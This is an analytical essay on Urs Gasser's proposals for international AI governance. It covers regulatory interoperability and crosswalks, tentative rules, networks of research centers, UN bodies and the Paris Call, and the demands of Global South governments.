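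One technical file could meet many of the requirements in different countries. It would describe what the software is for, where its training data came from, how often it is wrong for different groups of applicants, and when a bank employee should overrule it. The company would run the tests once and translate the results.

The company still has to work out the bank's position under each law separately. The EU act divides duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. The Korean act distinguishes businesses that develop AI from businesses that offer products or services with it. In the EU, a rejected applicant can also ask the bank to explain the software's role in the decision and the main reasons for the decision. The Korean act also refers to meaningful explanations, but only as far as they are technically and reasonably possible.

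The same finding can also have different consequences. Suppose the tests show that the software wrongly rejects applicants over 60 twice as often as younger ones. Under the EU act, the company must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it can properly declare that the system conforms. It can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these duties. In Korea, the ministry would normally order a correction first. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

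Aligned modules would save this company a lot of testing and writing, but it would still need lawyers in both places. Small companies would probably benefit most, because they have fewer sales to cover the cost of a second set of tests. That partly answers the objection that fragmented rules favor large companies.

### What countries had achieved by 2026

The most direct attempts at alignment are crosswalks, tables that match the requirements of two frameworks. In 2023 NIST and Singapore published one between NIST's risk-management framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. NIST and Japan followed in 2024 with crosswalks to Japan's AI guidelines for business. A company that has worked through one framework can use a crosswalk to see what else the other requires.

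Most of these crosswalks connect voluntary frameworks, which limits their legal value. NIST did include the AI Act in a January 2023 crosswalk, but it matched broad qualities such as safety and fairness to a draft that legislators later changed. No crosswalk obliges a regulator to accept an assessment done under another country's framework. Mutual recognition would create that obligation, and the AI Act leaves some room for it. The EU may authorize testing bodies in countries with which it has an agreement, if those bodies meet the act's requirements.

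Companies have asked for this kind of recognition. In August 2025, OpenAI urged California to treat developers that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as complying with state requirements. SB 53, which California passed the following month, does not do this. But the law and the code both require developers of the most capable models to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a company can use much of the same text for both. This is close to what Gasser means by a module, and the federal government had no part in it.

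In February 2025 the OECD opened a common reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, in which developers of advanced AI answer the same questions about how they identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. About twenty organizations took part in the first round, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD published their answers, so anyone can compare what these companies say they do. However, participation is voluntary, and companies answer largely in their own words. The questions also concern the organization as a whole, so the loan software's file would still be needed.

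Developers can also look up ways to test for bias or explain a system's output in the OECD's catalog of tools and metrics, but a listing there does not mean that any regulator accepts the tool. By 2026, governments had made their frameworks easier to compare but had done much less to get one country's assessments accepted in another.

### Rivals and unequal partners

Interoperability works best when both sides gain from it, and strategic rivals may not. Gasser describes the United States, Europe and China as being in an AI arms race and points to the stalled talks on banning lethal autonomous weapons. A shared risk assessment would not persuade a government to give up a weapon it expects its rival to build.

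Rival countries may even want their systems to stay separate. In *Interop*, Palfrey and Gasser observed that China was developing its own technical standards outside the international bodies, partly for security and commercial advantage, and that American officials were beginning to think similarly. In the 2015 paper, Gasser accepted that friction between legal systems can sometimes help, because more varied digital systems are harder to attack all at once.

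Cooperation on ordinary products is still possible. After China joined the World Trade Organization, it brought its intellectual property law much closer to American and European law, although the three never became identical. Rivals that trade with each other might similarly accept common tests for medical software, but they are much less likely to share evaluations of military systems.

Countries with less bargaining power tend to be the ones that adjust, as China did when it changed its laws to satisfy its trading partners. Smaller countries are in an even weaker position. In the 2015 paper, Gasser cites Weber's point that legal interoperability can help countries move up in the global economy or reinforce existing power structures, depending on what governments choose.

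Assessment forms could spread in the same way. The AI Act instructs the EU's AI Office to write a questionnaire for banks and other deployers that have to assess effects on fundamental rights. If multinational banks use it everywhere, regulators in other countries may find it easiest to accept the same form, even though the AI Office wrote it with European rights in mind. This would be a milder Brussels effect than copying the whole act, since each country could still decide which systems to allow, but a form affects which harms people look for.

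Two identical forms can also be used to assess different things. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The international standard on risk management, ISO 31000, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which for a company usually means the company's own objectives. A lender using the ISO definition might record unfair rejections as a threat to its reputation, and rate them as minor if few customers complain. Under the AI Act's definition, it would have to consider how the rejections harm applicants. A crosswalk that matches requirements only because both are called "risk assessment" would miss this difference.

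### Do common modules help regulators learn?

Gasser wants countries to keep different rules so that regulators can learn from them, but he also wants parts of those rules to become more similar. Whether these aims conflict depends on which parts countries align.

Two countries might have different rules on automated lending. One lets rejected applicants demand a human review, and the other requires yearly audits. Suppose the first reports that 3% of rejected applicants won their reviews, while auditors in the second find that 8% of rejections were wrong. The lower figure doesn't show that the first rule works better, because many people with a good case never ask for a review. If both countries audited a random sample of rejections in the same way, regulators could compare the results. Countries would then learn more from having different rules, which would raise *q*, the chance in the earlier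 worked example that they converge on the better rule.

If every country uses a common form, they may all overlook the same things. A form that counts wrongful rejections, for example, will not show that some people have stopped applying for loans. If each country designs its own form, one country may include a question about this. A common form can also be difficult to replace once thousands of companies have built their procedures around it. Gasser describes this problem with the internet's basic protocols, which lack built-in security. So many systems depend on them that engineers add security on top instead of starting again.

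Palfrey and Gasser write that the things railway companies agreed to do alike "had to be the right things". For AI, Gasser names candidates for alignment but gives no test for choosing among them. His reasons for valuing diversity suggest first aligning the evidence that countries require, as a common disclosure rule would. Countries would also need to leave room on the disclosure form for national questions, and revise the common part when one of those questions uncovers a harm that the others had missed.

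## Which institutions does he favor, and what part would the Global South and research centers play?

If countries share a disclosure form, someone has to maintain it, collect the results and propose changes. Gasser has written a good deal about how an institution with that job should behave, but very little about which institution it should be.

### Tentative rules and the people who apply them

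Gasser wants what the innovation scholars Kuhlmann, Stegmaier and Konrad call tentative governance, meaning provisional rules that allow experiment and revision. In his 2024 magazine essay, he applies the idea to anyone who makes AI rules, including industry bodies. He thinks they should be able to update a rule easily, and to rewrite or revoke it when it no longer serves its purpose. They should also allow controlled experiments, such as regulatory sandboxes.

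In his book chapter, Gasser adds performance benchmarks and evaluation. Benchmarks can test the rule as well as the product that a controlled experiment tests. For instance, a health ministry might let ten hospitals use a diagnostic system under lighter supervision for a year, after deciding how many missed diagnoses would end the trial.

Tentative rules have drawbacks. Gasser warns that guardrails that do not last may damage public trust in the state as well as in AI. Frequent revision could probably do the same, though he does not say so. A rule that is easy to revoke is also easy for a lobbyist to remove, and he leaves open who should have the power to revoke it.

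He also repeatedly calls for capacity building, which includes AI literacy, technical assistance, and training for civil servants and business leaders. He thinks countries should cooperate on it. In his view, skills on the ground are "often as important as the policy choices made in halls of power".

The chapter cites some evidence for this from Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who studied how companies in the United States and Europe protected privacy before the EU's current law. They found that awareness, support from senior managers and professional culture were critical to the results, whatever approach the legislature had taken. The companies all operated in rich countries, however. Skills may matter even more where a regulator has only a handful of technical staff, but they did not test this.

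### What is missing internationally

According to *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger conclude in their 2024 Foreign Policy essay that the world has no institutions to help countries experiment with rules and learn from the results. They find existing institutions ill-suited to the task, citing the Bretton Woods system, the postwar economic order built around the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They suggest that entirely different institutions may be necessary and look to past technological breakthroughs for possible models.

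The round-up leaves out the reasons for this conclusion, but the rest of Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's argument suggests one. The Bretton Woods conference created the Fund to uphold a common system of exchange rates, whereas they want an institution that helps countries compare different rules.

The contrast is only partial, because the Fund and the Bank also collect data and advise governments. For years the Bank ranked countries' business regulations in its *Doing Business* report. It abandoned the report in 2021, after investigators found that staff had altered data under pressure from the Bank's leadership. An institution that compared AI rules would face the same temptation to alter data, since governments and companies would care how it scored them.

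Gasser has not settled on a design. In his chapter, he cites a review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos that sorts proposals for international AI institutions into seven types, including those that would build scientific or political consensus, coordinate policy, enforce restrictions, conduct joint research or distribute the benefits of AI, but he does not choose among them. In the magazine essay, he encourages such proposals without endorsing them, calling them "invitations" to design better guardrails. In a February 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, he and Mayer-Schönberger call for institutions that keep learning, but they do not name an international one.

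He gives ICANN as a precedent for a new technology producing a new kind of institution. The rise of the internet led to the creation of this nonprofit, which coordinates domain names and gives companies and civil society a role alongside governments. But ICANN manages a technical system in which everyone benefits from unique addresses, and countries have no comparable shared interest in agreeing on AI regulation.

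### Exporting EU rules

Gasser warns against legal transplants, or rules that one country copies from another, when they ignore local conditions. His cautionary example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He says debates about a Brussels effect from the AI Act should take this into account, particularly for "majority world" countries, his term for the Global South.

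Companies help cause the Brussels effect by applying the EU standard everywhere. Crum explains that they cannot easily leave a market as large as the EU's, and that making a separate product for other countries may be impossible or too expensive. Governments may also match the GDPR to keep personal data flowing to and from Europe.

ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) attributes this spread to the EU's economic power. ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually favors lighter regulation of technology, contrasts two claims from a speech by Charles Michel, then president of the European Council. Michel presented other countries' adoption of EU rules as agreement with European values, but also said the EU's influence rested on its prosperity and economic power. Both claims can be true, but a government that adopts a law to protect its trade may have little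 interest in enforcing it.

Gasser does not name a country where a copy of the GDPR failed, so his warning is hard to check. Elizabeth Denham, a former British information commissioner, has described a more selective kind of borrowing, close to what he recommends. She told Canadian parliamentarians, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, that many African and South American countries take inspiration from the GDPR without copying and pasting it. They share its principles but have different cultures and legal systems.

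The AI Act has had fewer imitators than the GDPR. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru already had two AI laws resembling the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Analysts warned that Peru lacked the oversight to make its laws effective. This case illustrates Gasser's concern better than the GDPR in general does, because Peru's legislature borrowed the rules before the state could enforce them.

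He raised the same problem at the Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy research center in Bangkok. TUM's *Prof. Gasser visits the Thailand Development Research Institute* lists three questions from the discussion, without answers. One was how to build local capacity while enacting AI policies, so that new divides do not open between the majority world and the Global North, or between the public and private sectors. If a country passes an AI law before training people, companies may understand the law better than the officials who enforce it.

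Another question was whether global AI governance would resemble a chessboard, on which states compete, or a web of connections. It referred to a Chinese announcement of October 18, almost certainly the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China called for a greater voice for developing countries. The third was what guardrails should be like when nobody knows which risks will emerge. Gasser's chapter partly answers this with a list of design principles that includes diversity, plasticity and self-constraint.

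### A network of research centers

Gasser has already helped build one international network, the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers. Academic institutes founded it in 2012 at a symposium at Harvard's Berkman center. Gasser was then the center's executive director, and the center incubated the network.

Institutes in Berlin, Turin and Rio de Janeiro then took over coordination, according to the Global Network of Internet & Society Research Centers' *Roadmap 2017-18* (2017). The network had 64 members according to an earlier announcement, Nexa Center's *The Network of Centers welcomes 8 new participants*, and more than 70 by the time of the roadmap.

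*Governance of Online Intermediaries* (Gasser and Schulz, 2015), a study of services such as search engines and social media platforms, shows how the centers compare national rules. Researchers first agreed on broad questions and a working definition. An intermediary had to stand between content and users, matter to public communication, and not be a traditional news outlet. Contributors then wrote case studies on Brazil, the EU, India, South Korea, Thailand, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam, and discussed them in meetings and on calls. Finally, Gasser and Schulz looked for patterns across the cases.

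Most of the systems used notice and takedown, in which someone complains about content and the platform decides whether to remove it. But the incentives were different:

- In the United States, a law known as Section 230 generally protected platforms from liability for other people's content whether they removed it or left it up.
- South Korean law gave platforms a reason to remove content after a complaint even if it was legal.
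- In Turkey, people often went to court instead, partly because starting a criminal case cost them nothing.
- Thailand's licensing rules in practice applied only to local companies, which complied more readily than international ones and perhaps too readily.

These cases support Gasser's warning about transplants better than his brief reference to the GDPR does. A legislator who copied notice and takedown from a foreign statute could not tell from the text how local courts, costs and licensing would change the rule's effects. But the study is qualitative. It explains how a rule can go wrong without measuring how much lawful speech each system suppressed, so a government could not use it to judge which system performed best.

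The roadmap proposed more direct help for lawmakers. When a parliament debated a bill, centers elsewhere could quickly explain how a similar measure had worked in their countries. Established centers would mentor new ones, and members planned a summer school in Delhi on hate speech. Gasser wants regulators to exchange experience in roughly this way, but under the roadmap academics would do much of the comparing.

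Research centers would have no authority over the result. The Global Network of Internet & Society Centers' *Guiding Principles* make the network independent of governments and rule out formal positions on policy. The centers' directors steer the network by rough consensus, and each center chooses its own research. This independence lets a Brazilian scholar criticize Brazilian law without representing the government. It also means the network cannot bind a state, inspect a company or negotiate for anyone.

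### The symposium in Rio

The network's largest documented event on AI took place at Rio de Janeiro's Museum of Tomorrow in November 2017. Over three days, more than 170 participants from over 40 countries discussed AI and inclusion. The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio and the Berkman Klein Center organized it on the network's behalf, according to the center's *Charting a Roadmap to Ensure AI Benefits All*.

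The Berkman Klein Center compiled the symposium's results to inform a research agenda on AI and human development at Canada's International Development Research Centre, which supported the work. Its *IDRC Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion Outputs* (2018) sorts participants' questions by stage of an AI system's life, from design to evaluation, and by type of response, such as education or policymaking. Participants asked, for example, how to spread the wealth from AI beyond a few companies and whether global data mining amounts to digital colonialism.

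The organizers also recorded the criticism that inclusion often leaves underrepresented communities to do the work of being included. They proposed self-determination as an alternative or amendment, so that these communities would guide the systems and policies that affect them. They acknowledged that institutions in the Global North dominate research even on Southern problems and recommended designing studies jointly, though a Harvard center published the results.

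Gasser was listed as a speaker for a follow-up panel at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting convened by the UN, on how developing countries could take part in the debate on AI. However, the list of good questions does not show that anyone later answered them, and there is little evidence that the symposium changed any country's rules.

The network still appears to be active. On the undated page *Global Network of Internet & Society Centers*, a member of the network's leadership writes that it now has an independent hub and is starting new international research. Cyberbullying Research Center's *Co-Designing Generative Futures* notes that the network also worked with TUM, Berkman Klein and others on an event about generative AI. Eventbrite's *Global Network of Centers* page lists no upcoming events, but the network may advertise them elsewhere.

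### A central agency or a set of existing bodies

Others want a more powerful institution. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. The IAEA's inspectors check whether countries under its safeguards divert nuclear material to weapons.

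An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would suit cases where one country's mistake could cause irreversible harm elsewhere, which is where Gasser's preference for experiment is weakest. His main objection is feasibility, because he thinks competition between the leading powers reduces the chance of AI rules that every country accepts and someone enforces. The IAEA depends on states agreeing to inspections, and it refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Inspection would also be harder for AI, because software is easier to copy and hide than uranium.

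The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a less tidy result, a "regime complex" of several institutions with different functions. Much of it would come from adapting existing bodies, so governments could start sooner because these already have staff and members. This resembles Gasser's account of polycentric governance, but he and Mayer-Schönberger are less confident that old institutions can change how they work. They may be too pessimistic, since the OECD already compares its members' policies.

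Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for connecting such efforts and discusses making standards legitimate and responsive to different needs. A network of governments could achieve more than a network of universities because its members can change the law at home. But if only rich countries belong to it, other countries will again receive rules they did not help write.

### The UN processes and the Paris Call

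In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that overlap with what Gasser wants. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and each year summarize research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments and others share experience. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

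The Dialogue is the closer match, since it brings countries with different rules together without requiring them to agree. Neither body is responsible for testing which national rules work. The panel's mandate concerns AI itself, and at a diplomatic meeting a government has an incentive to describe its own law as a success. The institution that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger say is missing would have to collect comparable results between meetings.

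On November 23, 2026, Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The case against adopting uniform rules early counts against setting detailed duties that quickly, but much less against a framework that requires countries to report serious incidents and sets dates for revising the rules.

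Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories, among them France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could help regulators learn, but the most important evidence may come from the countries and companies that did not sign.

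| Arrangement | Possible contribution to learning | Binding power | Part for Southern governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of research centers | Compares national rules and trains researchers | None | None, though Southern centers belong |
| UN scientific panel | Summarizes research on AI | None | A vote in the Assembly that appoints it |
| Global Dialogue | Lets governments exchange experience | None | Open to every UN member |
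| Paris Call | Shares alerts about incidents | None | Only for those that sign |
| Proposed IAEA-style agency | Could report what inspectors find | Yes, if states agree to it | Depends on its treaty |

### What Southern institutions ask for

Many governments in the Global South want more than training. In the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in Kigali in April 2025, African countries called for affordable computing infrastructure and a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, asked for AI governance centered on the UN, access to the technology and capacity building for developing countries. Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, whereas only members have a vote in the G7 or the OECD.

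In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

Gasser's emphasis on capacity directly meets one of these demands and helps with another, because a delegation with trained staff can make better use of its vote. But a well-trained regulator in Nairobi still cannot test a large AI model without computing power and access to the model. Rumman Chowdhury, then a US science envoy for AI, made a related point after a trip to Fiji. In the summary of her essay in *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, she criticizes programs that expand digital access without enough money for safeguards and evaluation.

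Training also does not by itself share the income from AI. Gasser cites a review that lists seven types of institution, one of which would distribute benefits and access. That type is the closest to what these governments ask for, but Gasser only mentions it and does not endorse it.

His preferred forums include Southern researchers and companies, but that does not give their governments a vote. Even capacity building can repeat the problem the Rio organizers described if universities in Europe and the United States choose what to teach. Southern research centers could run the comparisons themselves and decide which harms to measure, but they would need long-term funding, and Gasser does not say in his essay or chapter who should provide it.
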